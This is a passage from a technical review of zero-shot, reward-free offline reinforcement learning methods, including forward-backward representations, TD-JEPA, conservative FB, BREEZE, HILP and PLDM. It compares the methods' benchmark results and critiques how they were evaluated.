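| Goals only | 66.0 | 6.6 | 23.5 | 8.3 | 26.1 |
| Linear only | 6.0 | 55.5 | 14.4 | 50.5 | 31.6 |
| Networks only | 24.0 | −6.6 | 18.5 | 65.4 | 25.3 |
| Goals and networks | 52.0 | 5.1 | 19.7 | 58.6 | 33.8 |
| Linear and networks | 8.0 | 47.9 | 14.8 | 58.5 | 32.3 |
| Goals and linear | 54.0 | 67.1 | 10.7 | 55.8 | 46.9 |
| All three | 48.8 | 55.2 | 21.3 | 63.8 | 47.3 |

FRE could hardly move the ant in a requested direction when trained without linear rewards, and it reached goals at most 24 per cent of the time when trained without goal rewards. Moving in a direction is close to a linear reward, since it depends on the ant's velocity along two axes, so the training rewards nearly included the direction test. Success on the direction tasks is therefore weaker evidence than success on the path tasks that FRE generalises to new kinds of reward. When trained only on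 neural-network rewards, which nobody had designed with paths in mind, FRE scored 65.4 on the path tasks.

Frans and colleagues take these results as evidence that performance scales smoothly with the diversity of training rewards, but the last two rows suggest a weaker effect. Adding random networks to goals and linear functions raised the average from 46.9 to 47.3, well within the spread of 7 points. The random networks improved scores on the noise reward and the paths but lowered them on goals and directions. Because the training budget was fixed, each added reward family left less training for the others, and the goal-reaching score fell from 66.0 with goals alone to 48.8 with all three families.

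The functional reward encoding paper calls its choice of training rewards "somewhat ad hoc" and says it is unclear whether a best general choice exists. Someone who knows roughly what the test tasks will be can add suitable rewards, such as random functions of position or of velocity alone. This makes the policy more useful for those tasks but brings back some of the task knowledge that reward-free training was supposed to avoid.

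FB and successor features have the same problem, because their generality depends on which task vectors they draw in training.

### Taking the tasks from recorded behaviour

Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026) argue in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* that drawing task vectors uniformly wastes most of the training. A policy's feature occupancy, ψ, is its successor features averaged over the usual starting states, so its return for a task vector z is ψ · z. A learner can tell good policies from bad ones only if their returns differ.

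Suppose z is a random direction of length 1 in d dimensions. The variance of the return across policies, averaged over such vectors, is then

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d) / d,

where each λ is the variance of feature occupancy along one direction. The division by d appears because a random vector spreads its squared length evenly over all d directions. If the laws of physics let behaviour vary along only three directions, each with variance 1, the result is 0.06 for d = 50 and 0.003 for d = 1,000. Most random tasks hardly distinguish one policy from another.

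The evidence for this diagnosis is mostly experimental, because the formula alone does not prove that training must fail. Multiplying every reward by the same number leaves the best policy unchanged, so a small signal does harm only if errors in the Q-values do not shrink with it. Some implementations, including TD-JEPA, also draw task vectors of length √d, which cancels the division.

Their remedy is to take tasks from the dataset:

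1. Cut 10,000 stretches of random length from the recorded trajectories.
2. Add up the discounted features along each stretch and scale the total to length 1. The result is the task vector that gives that stretch its highest possible reward.
3. Fit a mixture of bell curves to these vectors, and draw training tasks from the mixture.

The rest of the zero-shot method stays the same. The recorded stretch only shows that the task concerns something the body can do, so it need not be optimal for its task vector.

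Bendib and colleagues tested this on the Cheetah, Walker and Quadruped with ExORL's RND data, using seven ways of learning the features. Scores rose by 20 per cent on average, with clear gains in 13 of 15 comparisons and similar scores in the other two. One experiment compared several sources of training tasks:

| Source of training tasks | Cheetah | Walker | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random vectors | 464 | 560 | 634 |
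| Whole trajectories | 482 | 488 | 421 |
| Stretches of trajectories | 512 | 579 | 678 |
| Mixture fitted to the stretches | 579 | 611 | 704 |

Whole trajectories did badly on the Quadruped because it often fails to recover after a fall, so failure dominates the totals. The mixture did better than the raw stretches, probably because it can produce tasks that lie between recorded behaviours. The mixture's improvement over uniform vectors on the Quadruped is uncertain because the spread across runs was 124 points for uniform vectors and 64 for the mixture.

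The task vector's dimension, d, had a larger effect. With uniformly sampled vectors, scores often dropped rapidly beyond 100 dimensions, and on Cheetah and Walker they were close to failure at 750 and 1,000. With tasks from the data, scores stayed fairly stable. In theory, a longer task vector can represent more rewards, but with uniform sampling the extra dimensions made the policies worse at the tasks people cared about.

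The 20 per cent figure may overstate the gain over common practice, because the baseline drew every task vector uniformly, whereas Touati and colleagues drew half of theirs from states in the dataset. The method also favours behaviour that is common in the recordings, so it may neglect things the body can do but rarely did. All the test rewards were for locomotion, such as standing, running or jumping. Bendib and colleagues did not test goal-reaching, so their work improves structured-reward tasks but does not address the blurring of goals.

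### Separate codes for states and tasks

TD-JEPA addresses a different part of the problem. It combines temporal-difference learning, the family of methods that includes the Bellman update, with the joint-embedding predictive architecture, in which a network predicts a learned summary of future data instead of the raw data. TD-JEPA learns two summaries of each state. The state encoder φ keeps what the policy needs for control, and the task encoder ψ provides the features that describe rewards. Bagatella and colleagues suggest that for a robot crossing a building, φ might keep joint positions and speeds while ψ keeps the layout of the rooms.

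A predictor T connects the two. Training moves its output towards

T(φ(s), a, z) ← ψ(s′) + γ · T(φ(s′), a′, z),

where s′ is the recorded next state and a′ is the action that the policy for z would choose there. A mirror-image loss, in which φ and ψ swap roles, trains the task encoder. After training, T approximates the successor features of ψ, so choosing actions and finding z by regression work as they do with ordinary successor features.

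Both losses would be minimised if φ and ψ were zero for every state. Bagatella and colleagues proved that, with a suitable initialisation, an idealised version of the training cannot collapse to this solution. In practice, they also add a penalty that keeps the features distinct.

The comparison covered eight methods on 65 tasks, with each method tuned and all of them given similar networks. Twenty tasks used ExORL data and mostly structured rewards, and 45 were goal tasks from OGBench. Given joint positions and other state measurements, TD-JEPA was no better than FB overall. It averaged 661 on the ExORL tasks against FB's 648, and reached 38.0 per cent of the OGBench goals against FB's 39.0. Given camera images, TD-JEPA clearly outscored FB on the ExORL tasks, by 629 to 456, but the two were again close on the OGBench goals, at 41.3 and 39.9 per cent.

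Two details of the goal experiments show how awkward goals are for a linear method. Bagatella and colleagues found that adding 1 to every reward before the regression significantly improved the scores. A likely reason is that the original reward is −1 everywhere except at the goal, so the regression mostly fits that constant. The shifted reward is 0 everywhere except at the goal, where it is 1. They also had to keep the policies close to the recorded actions on OGBench, whose data cover fewer actions than ExORL's.

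The zero-shot policy was also a useful starting point for further training. On the hardest task in each ExORL environment, with camera images as input, fine-tuning it with TD3 on the actual reward took far less data than training from scratch. This is no longer zero-shot, but it is useful when some extra training is possible.

### Sparse codes for sharper goals

In *Sparse-TD-JEPA*, Nakshbandi, An and Du (2026) looked at why TD-JEPA's policies miss goals. They plotted the reward that the regression reconstructs across a maze and found it high over almost the whole room containing the goal. In one episode, the ant walked in and out of that room until time ran out. In others, it only circled near its starting position.

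Their change adds one line to the training code. It penalises the sum of the absolute values of the entries in ψ(s), after scaling the vector to length √d. At this fixed length, the sum is smallest when only one entry is nonzero and largest when all entries have the same magnitude. For d = 50, it ranges from 7.1 to 50. Because the penalty cannot shrink the vector, it can only push each state's code to concentrate on fewer entries.

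The table compares the results with earlier methods. HILP, a 2024 method, encodes states so that the distance between two codes matches the travel time between the states, which suits it to reaching goals. The ExORL column gives average return out of 1,000, and the other columns give the percentage of goals reached. "Navigate" recordings show ants walking to goals, "stitch" recordings require the agent to join pieces of trajectories, and "explore" recordings are low-quality but cover much of the maze. The last column averages four sets of tasks in which a robot arm moves cubes, handles drawers and windows, or presses buttons.

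| Method | ExORL rewards | AntMaze, navigate | AntMaze, stitch | AntMaze, explore | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian features | 591 | 36 | 17 | 1 | 7 |
| HILP | 620 | 68 | 31 | 2 | 35 |
| FB | 648 | 55 | 60 | 52 | 17 |
| TD-JEPA | 661 | 64 | 51 | 20 | 23 |
| Sparse-TD-JEPA | 714 | 78 | 68 | 27 | 29 |

Sparse-TD-JEPA improved on TD-JEPA in all 13 environments and datasets. The average rose by 8 per cent on the ExORL rewards and by 27 per cent on the OGBench goals, from 38.0 to 48.4. The largest improvement on ExORL was on Quadruped, from 691 to 801. The larger gain on goals fits the idea that blurring was limiting TD-JEPA, and the gain on structured rewards means that sharper codes did not reduce performance there.

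The reason for the sparse encoder's advantage is less certain than the advantage itself. Nakshbandi and colleagues first suggest that irrelevant numbers in the code pick up accidental correlations with the few rewarded states. These errors should fade as the number of labelled states grows, but in their tests the advantage stayed about the same from 10,000 labelled states to the full dataset. They also prove that rotating a fixed set of features into a sparser form would leave the reconstructed reward unchanged. The sparsity penalty must therefore lead the encoder to learn different features, and their analysis does not predict which ones.

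The sharper signal explains only part of the improvement. On the large maze with "navigate" data, success rose from 57 to 71 per cent even though the reconstructed reward did not track distance to the goal significantly better than before. On the button puzzle, success rose from 16 to 22 per cent even though neither method's reconstructed reward tracked distance to the goal.

The size of the gains also depends on how the researchers chose their runs. Nakshbandi and colleagues report keeping the hyperparameter setting with the highest final score for each random seed. Their figures for the earlier methods match those published by Bagatella and colleagues, who picked one setting per environment. If only the sparse runs were selected seed by seed, chance variation would inflate the new method's scores more. On the large "stitch" maze, TD-JEPA's scores varied by about 8 points from seed to seed.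 Keeping the best of four equally good settings for each seed would add about 8 points to the average, roughly half of the reported gain of 15. On the ExORL tasks, the new runs also had 3 million training steps, against 2 million in the earlier paper.

The "explore" column matters most for learning from non-expert data. There, FB reached 52 per cent of the goals, almost twice as many as Sparse-TD-JEPA. HILP reached almost none, although it did well on the "navigate" recordings. The best method therefore differed between recordings of purposeful walking and recordings of exploration, even though the mazes and the type of task were the same.

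## Small and narrow datasets

Most zero-shot results so far come from large datasets of agents exploring on purpose. Few organisations have similar data. A heating controller's log, for example, records it doing much the same thing every day. Jeen and colleagues ran the main experiments on small, narrow datasets in a paper first released in 2023 and published in 2024. Work from 2025 and 2026 has improved on their methods and also made their gains look smaller.

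### Why FB overestimates

FB has more opportunities to overestimate values than an ordinary offline algorithm, because it can overestimate actions missing from the data for every task vector it draws, not just for one reward. All the tasks share the same two networks, so an error for one task vector can spread to others.

Cutting an exploratory dataset makes this worse, because fewer of the policy's preferred actions then have a recorded action close by.

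Jeen and colleagues showed that FB can fail even when the data are sufficient for the task. They deleted every transition with a push to the left from the RND recording of the maze. The mass starts in the upper left and has to reach one of two goals, and the remaining data still contain what is needed for both. After a million training steps, even FB's best attempts reached neither goal, because it kept assigning high values to leftward pushes, which were absent from the data. A conservative version of FB, trained on the same data, reached both.

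### Penalising values or visits

The conservative version adapts CQL's penalty on unsupported actions. Jeen and colleagues call it value-conservative FB (VC-FB). Its loss is

FB loss + α × average of [log Σ exp(F(s, a, z) · z) − F(s, a_rec, z) · z].

The sum runs over the possible actions a, and a_rec is the action in the recording. The logarithm of the sum is a smooth version of the maximum, so the bracket measures how far the highest action value exceeds the recorded action's value. Suppose the network assigns 5 to the recorded action and 8 and 1 to the two untried ones. The bracket is then 8.05 − 5 = 3.05, and training pushes the 8 down and the 5 up. If the untried actions have values of 2 and 1, the bracket is only 0.07 and training has little to correct.

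CQL does this for one reward, whereas VC-FB averages the bracketed term over many task vectors. The method can't sum over every possible action when actions are continuous, so it samples nine: three at random, three from the current policy in this state, and three from the current policy in the next state.

Choosing α by hand made the results fragile, so training adjusts it automatically. The user sets a budget for the average of the bracketed term (50 in the ExORL experiments). α grows when the average is above the budget and falls towards zero when it is below, where the method behaves like plain FB. These additions increased the training time from about four hours to twelve on one graphics processor.

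The other variant, measure-conservative FB (MC-FB), replaces the final z in both terms with B(s′) for a random recorded state s′. The bracket then compares predicted visits instead of values, and the penalty amounts to assuming that an unknown action probably leads to none of the recorded states. Fewer predicted visits mean a lower Q-value only if rewards are never negative, which Jeen and colleagues assume. With a reward of −1 per step, the penalty would make unknown actions look better.

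### Cutting the data to 100,000 transitions

The main test used 17 tasks, with five for the Quadruped and four each for the Walker, the Maze and the Jaco arm. Jeen and colleagues chose three ExORL collectors, RND, DIAYN and random actions, which they regarded as high, medium and low in quality. They drew 100,000 transitions at random from each recording. This makes a dataset smaller but not narrower, because the sample still comes from every stage of the collector's run. A real log of the same length would probably be more repetitive.

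The table gives the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of the scores. The maximum for each task is 1,000.

| Method | Trained on the test task's rewards? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Laplacian features | No | 92 |
| GC-IQL | No | 95 |
| FB | No | 99 |
| CQL | Yes | 128 |
| MC-FB | No | 136 |
| VC-FB | No | 148 |

VC-FB scored about 50 per cent higher than FB, and MC-FB about 37 per cent higher. (The paper's text swaps these two percentages.) Both also beat CQL, although CQL trained a separate policy for each task with that task's rewards. Jeen and colleagues found this surprising, but tuning may partly explain it. Their CQL used a small fixed penalty weight of 0.01, taken from the ExORL benchmark, while the FB variants adjusted theirs during training because fixed weights had worked badly. CQL's single-task score may therefore not be a fair upper bound.

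CQL also beat offline TD3 overall, the opposite of the result on large exploratory datasets. This fits the idea that conservatism matters most when data are limited.

The scores are low in absolute terms, and still somewhat inflated, because the researchers tested each method's policy at regular intervals during training and reported the point at which it scored best across tasks. Someone with only a log of old behaviour could not pick that point, because they would have no way to test the policy.

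Conservatism helped most on the small RND dataset, where VC-FB scored 2.5 times as high as FB and MC-FB 1.8 times as high. Both also beat CQL on that dataset in every environment except the Jaco arm. On DIAYN data, they scored about 1.3 times as high as CQL. On random data, all the methods did similarly badly, except that CQL did better on the Jaco arm, though its scores there were still only 32 to 53.

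GC-IQL, the goal-reaching method, did well on Maze but scored lower on average than every zero-shot method on Walker and Quadruped, where a single goal state is a poor substitute for the tasks' rewards.

### What conservatism repaired

The Walker results on RND data show how much of the damage came from wrong values and how much from having less data:

| Task | FB, 100,000 transitions | VC-FB, 100,000 transitions | FB, full dataset |
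|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 558 | 624 | 928 |
| Walk | 184 | 446 | 821 |
| Run | 101 | 179 | 281 |
| Flip | 163 | 325 | 525 |

On average, VC-FB recovered a little over a third of the performance FB lost when the dataset shrank. A penalty cannot recover movements missing from the sample, so missing data probably explains part of the remaining gap. The penalty may also explain part of it by being too indiscriminate.

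In the Maze, some information was missing from the data, and some was there but the method failed to use it. No method reached the bottom right corner, diagonally opposite the start, from the small RND or DIAYN data, not even TD3 and CQL trained on the reward for that goal. But on the DIAYN data, TD3 scored 796 for the top right corner and 799 for the bottom left, while FB and VC-FB scored 0 for both, so the data evidently contained the necessary transitions. VC-FB scored 910 for the top left corner, but the mass starts there. Overestimation can't fully explain the failures at the other corners, because VC-FB was designed to remove it. A short task vector plausibly contributes by blurring goals together.

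The general failure has a similar exception on the small random dataset, where GC-IQL scored 925 for the top left corner and VC-FB scored 26. The task is to stay near the starting point, which takes very little data, but the zero-shot methods could not do it reliably.

Jeen and colleagues also tested which tasks the penalty should cover. A third variant applied it only to the task vectors of recorded states, on the theory that people will ask for those tasks. It scored 108, compared with 148 for VC-FB, which applies the penalty to random task vectors. The recorded states in a small dataset cover too few tasks for the penalty to protect the rest. For the tasks a policy practises on, however, Bendib and colleagues found that vectors taken from the data beat random ones by 20 per cent. The two results are compatible, because Bendib and colleagues changed which policies the method learns, used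 whole stretches of behaviour instead of single states and worked with larger datasets.

With the full datasets, conservatism changed little on average:

| Dataset | FB | VC-FB | MC-FB |
|---|---|---|---|
| RND | 389 | 390 | 396 |
| DIAYN | 269 | 280 | 283 |
| Random | 111 | 131 | 133 |

The conservative variants' advantage was about 20 per cent on random data and close to zero on RND data. On RND data, it shrank steadily as the dataset grew from 100,000 to 10 million transitions.

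The conclusion that conservatism does not reduce performance on large, varied datasets holds for these averages but not for the Quadruped. With the full DIAYN data, VC-FB averaged 266 over the Quadruped's five tasks, while FB averaged 544 and MC-FB 547. These runs used only three random seeds and varied a lot, but they give a user with plenty of data more reason to choose MC-FB than VC-FB.

Jeen and colleagues took Walker models trained on the small random dataset and continued training them on RND data, but the models improved no faster than new ones trained from scratch. Training the models online on a chosen task for 500,000 steps did not improve them at all.

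### Recordings of a single task

Data can also be narrow because the recorded agent worked on only one task. Jeen and colleagues tested this with two bodies from D4RL, Walker2D and HalfCheetah, which both have to move forwards. The "medium" datasets come from one half-trained policy, "medium-replay" contains all the data an agent collected while training to that level, and "medium-expert" combines expert runs with weaker ones. The test task is the one the recorded agent was learning, so these experiments test whether a method trained without rewards can recover a behaviour that the data plainly contain, not generality.

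| Dataset | CQL | Laplacian features | FB | MC-FB | VC-FB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 36 | 4 | 3 | 32 | 39 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 42 | 29 | 7 | 20 | 31 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 43 | 26 | 3 | 24 | 27 |
| Walker2D, medium | 70 | 7 | 7 | 36 | 42 |
| Walker2D, medium-replay | 13 | 11 | 12 | 22 | 20 |
| Walker2D, medium-expert | 102 | 15 | 3 | 74 | 82 |
| All | 48 | 15 | 5 | 28 | 34 |

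An expert scores about 100 on this scale. FB failed on every dataset, even when half the data came from an expert, and its overall score was 10 per cent of CQL's. MC-FB scored 5.6 times as much as FB and VC-FB 6.8 times as much, but both still scored below CQL overall. Conservatism could help most here because the required behaviour was in the data. Jeen and colleagues suspect that narrow data need a more careful choice of penalty strength, and suggest that methods like IQL, which never evaluate untried actions, would be less sensitive to that choice.

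### Good behaviour under the wrong reward

A high score on narrow data does not show that the policy learned from its reward. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) trained standard offline algorithms on D4RL data after replacing the true rewards with zeros, random numbers or the true rewards multiplied by −1. On several datasets for the Hopper, a one-legged body that has to move forwards without falling, these policies did much better than the recorded behaviour and better than behaviour cloning. A few beat policies trained on the true reward.

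They attribute this to pessimism and to how people happen to collect data. A sufficiently pessimistic algorithm treats anything outside the data as very bad. Li and colleagues proved that it therefore acts as if it were maximising whatever reward it receives under the constraint of never leaving the recorded states and actions, a tendency they call a "survival instinct". If the only way to stay inside the data for a long time is to behave well, the policy behaves well under any reward.

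A small grid world shows the mechanism. The agent gets a reward of +1 for touching a key and −1 for touching lava. Recordings end immediately if the agent touches lava and at a time limit if it wanders, but an agent that reaches the key can stay there forever. A pessimistic algorithm assigns the lowest possible value to whatever would have followed a recording that stopped early, so the key is the best destination even if the labelled reward is zero or negated. The algorithm found the key with all three wrong rewards, while behaviour cloning copied the recorded mistakes and failed.

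The Hopper data have the same pattern. An episode ends when the body falls, so longer episodes had higher scores, and in the "medium" dataset the score was almost proportional to length. When Li and colleagues trained with wrong rewards, they removed the transitions that ended episodes, so the only remaining sign of an ending was that the data stopped.

The effect has limits. HalfCheetah recordings all last 1,000 steps. In most cases, policies trained on them with wrong rewards at best roughly matched the recorded behaviour or a clone of it. The medium-replay data for Hopper and Walker2D contain many ways of staying upright, and policies trained on them with wrong rewards generally did worse than those trained with true ones. Training on varied data requires a correct reward to pick out the useful behaviour. Li and colleagues conclude that collecting diverse data can do harm when nobody can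 supply a good reward.

This doubt applies to the D4RL results for conservative FB. VC-FB's score of 39 on HalfCheetah medium could come from little more than imitating a policy that already ran forwards, and its 82 on Walker2D medium-expert could come partly from a tendency to stay upright. This is only a possibility, particularly because CQL, whose penalty VC-FB uses, performed poorly with wrong rewards on most of the Walker2D data.

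Staying within the data is less likely to explain the ExORL results. Episodes there have a fixed length, the agents that collected the data had no task, and one model had to handle several tasks. Staying within the data cannot by itself make a model both walk and flip. The tasks do overlap, however, because the rewards for walking and running include the reward for standing.

Li and colleagues propose that researchers always train with wrong rewards as well as the right one, and turn the results into a measure of how far the data do the work:

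bias = best return / (best return − worst return under the wrong rewards).

If the best possible return is 100 and the worst policy trained on a wrong reward still earns 80, the bias is 5. If that policy earns 0, the bias is 1 and the return depends entirely on the reward. The check would take almost no extra compute for FB, because negating a reward negates its task vector. A researcher could run the same trained model on −z and see whether the body reverses direction.

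### Staying inside the data: BREEZE

In *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (October 2025), Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues examined the successor measures predicted by FB and its conservative variant, MC-FB. A successor measure counts visits, so it cannot be negative. On two Walker tasks with RND data, both methods predicted many negative values, and others that were far too large. The MC-FB penalty only partly corrected these errors.

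Their method, BREEZE, takes up the idea that Jeen and colleagues had left for later and builds IQL's approach into FB. It has three main parts:

1. A new network V(s, z) learns a high expectile of F(s, a, z) · z over the recorded actions. An added loss trains F towards this value, where FB would use the value of whatever action the policy prefers.
2. The policy gives each recorded action a probability proportional to its frequency in the data times exp(α · advantage), where the advantage is F(s, a, z) · z − V(s, z) and α here sets how strongly values count. If two actions are equally common, their advantages are 0 and 20, and α is 0.05, the better one gets a probability of 73 per cent. An action that never occurs gets none.
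3. A diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, represents this policy. It can represent two quite different good actions without averaging them. At each step it proposes several actions, and the agent takes the one with the highest estimated value.

BREEZE also replaces the plain networks for F and B with attention-based ones. The table averages the scores over 12 combinations of four ExORL explorers (RND, APS, Proto and DIAYN) and three bodies (Walker, Jaco arm and Quadruped).

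| Data | FB | VC-FB | MC-FB | HILP | BREEZE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full datasets | 366 | 341 | 368 | 413 | 442 |
| 100,000 transitions | 193 | 211 | 198 | not reported | 311 |

BREEZE beat FB by 21 per cent on the full datasets and by 61 per cent on the small ones. On the small datasets, it led the three FB methods everywhere except on the Quadruped with Proto data. On the full datasets, HILP, which is built on travel times between states, was ahead in three of the 12 combinations. The small-data comparison omits HILP, so the size of BREEZE's lead there over methods outside the FB family is unknown.

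The table is also the closest thing to a replication of the earlier work. Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues ran the code that Jeen and colleagues had released. On 100,000 transitions, VC-FB beat FB by 9 per cent and MC-FB beat it by 2 per cent, compared with 50 and 37 per cent in the earlier work. The newer test omits Maze, uses some different Quadruped tasks, and replaces random data with APS and Proto. Still, a CQL-style penalty evidently does not give a large improvement on every small dataset.

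Conservatism accounts for only part of BREEZE's advantage. Replacing its diffusion model with a Gaussian policy lowered the score on Quadruped with full RND data from 725 to 530, though it raised Walker's slightly, from 693 to 707. Enlarging FB's original networks brought no gain. The best expectile was 0.99, which is nearly the maximum over recorded actions, so the method did best when it was conservative only about actions missing from the data. The diffusion model needs more computation because it takes several passes to generate an action.

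### Correcting the task vector afterwards

Biased data can also spoil a zero-shot policy after training, when the method turns a reward into a task vector. FB averages r(s)B(s) over recorded states, so the states that appear most often dominate the result. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with an agent that moves around a ring. Most of the data came from near the inner edge, and the rewards formed shapes such as a square or a cross. FB's task vector represented these rewards as a smooth blur that mostly fitted the inner region.

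Their method, ZOL, leaves the trained networks alone and searches for a better task vector. It relies on the concentrability ratio between the visits of the policy for z and the data. FB already contains this ratio. If W is the average of F(s₀, a₀, z) over the starting states, the ratio is approximately

w(s, a) = (1 − γ) · W · B(s, a),

where B takes the action as well as the state. The reason is that F · B is a count of discounted future visits, already divided by the frequency in the data, and multiplying by 1 − γ turns the count into a share of the agent's time.

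The ratio lets the method estimate a policy's return without running it. Suppose the only rewarded states, each with a reward of 1, make up 3 per cent of the data, and the policy would spend 30 per cent of its time there. The ratio w in those states is 10, so the average of w × r over the data is 0.03 × 10 × 1 = 0.3, the policy's true average reward. ZOL starts from FB's usual task vector and adjusts it step by step to raise this estimate. Penalties keep the vector near its starting point and discourage extreme ratios, which steers the search towards policies that mostly visit states the data cover well.

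On 16 tasks with RND data, the average score rose from 592.5 with FB to 627.2 with ZOL. The gains were largest on some of FB's weakest tasks, such as Cheetah Run, where the score rose from 125 to 190. Two rival methods that interact with the environment at test time scored 616.9 and 585.8. On OGBench, average success rose from 45 to 47 per cent, a small gain compared with the variation between runs, and ZOL did worse than FB on some mazes. The ranges reported for ExORL reflect variation across 100 test episodes per task, not across repeated training runs, so they understate the uncertainty.

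The RND data are varied, and Asadulaev and colleagues did not test ZOL on the small samples used for VC-FB and BREEZE. They also note that if a task requires the agent to spend a long time outside the recorded behaviour, adjusting the task vector can only trade some performance for some caution.

### Measuring the quality of a dataset

Anyone about to train on an old log would like to know beforehand whether it is good enough. Jeen and colleagues ranked their datasets by the published scores of offline TD3 on the Maze, and said that this was an imperfect stand-in. Their own results with TD3 on the small datasets, averaged over the tasks for each body, show how imperfect it is:

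| Body | RND ("high" quality) | DIAYN ("medium") | Random ("low") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 205 | 155 | 139 |
| Maze | 366 | 635 | 0 |
| Quadruped | 73 | 487 | 174 |
| Jaco arm | 0 | 0 | 18 |

Each dataset was the best for at least one body. The ranking also changed with dataset size. On the Quadruped, FB did better with RND data than with DIAYN data when trained on the full datasets, but much worse when trained on 100,000 transitions.

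*A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by Schweighofer, Radler and colleagues, offers two measures that are easier to define. Trajectory quality (TQ) describes how well the recorded agent did its job:

TQ = (average return in the data − return of a random policy) / (return of an expert − return of a random policy).

State-action coverage (SACo) measures how widely the policy that collected the data explored. It is the number of different state-action pairs in the dataset divided by the number in a reference dataset of the same size. The reference is the full training history of an online agent, which the researchers assumed to be the most varied data available. For example, if a dataset has an average return of 30, where random play earns 10 and an expert earns 90, its trajectory quality (TQ) is (30 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 0.25. If it contains 6,000 different pairs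 and the reference contains 20,000, its SACo is 0.3.

"A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning" reports on 6,750 policies, trained with nine algorithms on 150 datasets. The datasets came from six small environments and contained random, expert, mixed, noisy or full training-history data. Each was scored on trajectory quality (TQ), the normalised average return of its trajectories, and state-action coverage (SACo), the normalised number of unique state-action pairs. Behaviour cloning worked well only when TQ was high, and Q-learning without conservatism needed high SACo. Algorithms that stay close to the data did well if either measure was high, or if both were moderate. ExORL and D4RL show the same pattern.

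Neither measure works well for data whose future tasks are unknown. TQ needs a reward, so the same dataset has a different TQ for every task. Jeen and colleagues rejected the measures for this reason. SACo looks more promising because counting pairs requires no reward, but its reference dataset comes from an agent learning a particular task. SACo also weights every pair equally, so it would favour irrelevant exploration like that of ExORL's explorers with the Jaco arm.

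Counting is hard when states are continuous because almost every recorded state is unique. *Measuring Data Quality for Dataset Selection in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that estimating coverage becomes exponentially harder as the number of dimensions grows, and that the bounds of the state space may be unknown. The paper tries using the volume of the box defined by the smallest and largest recorded values of each state variable. This is a crude indicator because two recorded states at opposite corners would give the same volume as data spread throughout the box.

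The measures still work when the task is fixed. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) applied them to job scheduling, where the aim is to finish a set of jobs as early as possible, and found that coverage mattered more than trajectory quality. The paper attributes this to the reward at each step matching the final objective exactly and to all recorded schedules having the same length. The equal lengths also rule out the length effect that Li and colleagues found in the Hopper data. The paper also adds a third measure, the distance from the states that a high-quality policy visits to the nearest recorded data. This is closer to the coverage that the theory requires, but computing it takes a good policy for the task, which the owner of a reward-free log does not yet have.

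## Planning and trained policies compared on 23 navigation datasets

Real datasets differ in several ways at once, so measuring their coverage and trajectory quality cannot show which property made a method succeed or fail. In *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated 23 datasets in two simple navigation worlds, varying one property at a time, and compared six methods. The data contain no rewards, and the agents that produced them were not trying to reach any particular place.

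Four of the methods train a policy that takes a goal as input:

- GCBC (goal-conditioned behaviour cloning) copies the recorded action and treats a later state of the same trajectory as the goal.
- GCIQL, also written GC-IQL, applies implicit Q-learning to relabelled goals.
- HIQL uses one value function to train two policies, one that proposes subgoals and one that reaches them.
- CRL (contrastive reinforcement learning) learns how well a state matches a possible future goal, and trains a policy on that.

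HILP trains a policy that follows directions in a learned space. PLDM trains no policy at all.

### Searching for actions at test time

PLDM stands for planning with a latent dynamics model. An encoder h turns each image into a list of numbers, the latent state. A predictor f takes a latent state and an action and outputs the next latent state. Starting from ẑ₀ = h(s₀), the predictor runs on its own output:

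ẑₜ = f(ẑₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

Training minimises the squared distance between each prediction ẑₜ and h(sₜ), the encoding of the image the agent saw at that step. It uses no rewards or goals.

With this loss alone, the encoder can collapse, as TD-JEPA's can, and output the same numbers for every image. Sobal and colleagues therefore add terms that keep each number varying across images and over time, and that stop the numbers from duplicating one another. The variation over time matters because the walls of a room never move, so an encoder that stored only the walls would produce outputs that are easy to predict but no help in steering. They also train another small network to recover the action from two consecutive latent states, which it can do only if the states record where the agent is.

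At test time, PLDM encodes the current image and an image of the goal. It samples 500 action sequences, predicts the latent states each would lead to, and adds up their distances to the goal's latent state. The plan is an average of the sequences, with far more weight on those with a low total distance. The agent carries out the first action and plans again from the new image.

### Distances that match travel time

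Park, Kreiman and Levine (2024), in *Foundation Policies with Hilbert Representations*, introduced HILP. It learns an encoder φ for which

‖φ(s) − φ(g)‖ ≈ the fewest steps from s to g.

If the agent receives −1 per step until it reaches the goal, its best possible return is minus the fewest steps needed to get there. The value of reaching goal g from state s is therefore written as −‖φ(s) − φ(g)‖ and trained with IQL's expectile update.

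A policy then learns to move in every direction z of this space, with a reward of (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z for each step from s to s′. To reach a goal, it follows the direction from the current code to the goal's code. If the agent's code is (0, 0) and the goal's is (30, 40), the goal is 50 steps away and z is (0.6, 0.8). A step that changes the code by (0.6, 0.8) gets a reward of 1, while a step that changes it by (1, 0) gets 0.6. For tasks with other reward functions, z comes from a regression, as with successor features.

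Park and colleagues proved that following this direction is optimal if 4ε + δ < 1, where ε is the largest error, in steps, in any distance and δ is the largest error in where a single step lands. Even if δ is zero, the guarantee requires every distance to be accurate to within a quarter of a step, which is hard for a network to achieve when the trip takes 90 steps.

Some environments have no exact encoding. In a ring of four states, A, B, C and D, A and C are two steps apart, and B and D are each one step from both. The codes for B and D must therefore both lie exactly halfway between those for A and C, so B and D share a code although they are two steps apart. Distances between codes are also the same in both directions, so they cannot describe a ledge that the agent can drop from but not climb. According to *Hitting Time Isomorphism for Multi-Stage Planning with Foundation Policies* (2026),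 no earlier method combined distances that depend on direction with the triangle inequality (a detour is never shorter than the direct route) and a policy trained without goals.

Approximate distances are still useful, partly because planning with them takes little compute. HILP can sample recorded states, pick the one that minimises the larger of its distances to the agent and to the goal, and head there first. This state is roughly a halfway point, and repeating the step gives a nearer subgoal. On one dataset from a very large AntMaze, planning this way raised HILP's success rate from 21 to 59 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for GCIQL.

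### Two rooms and one door

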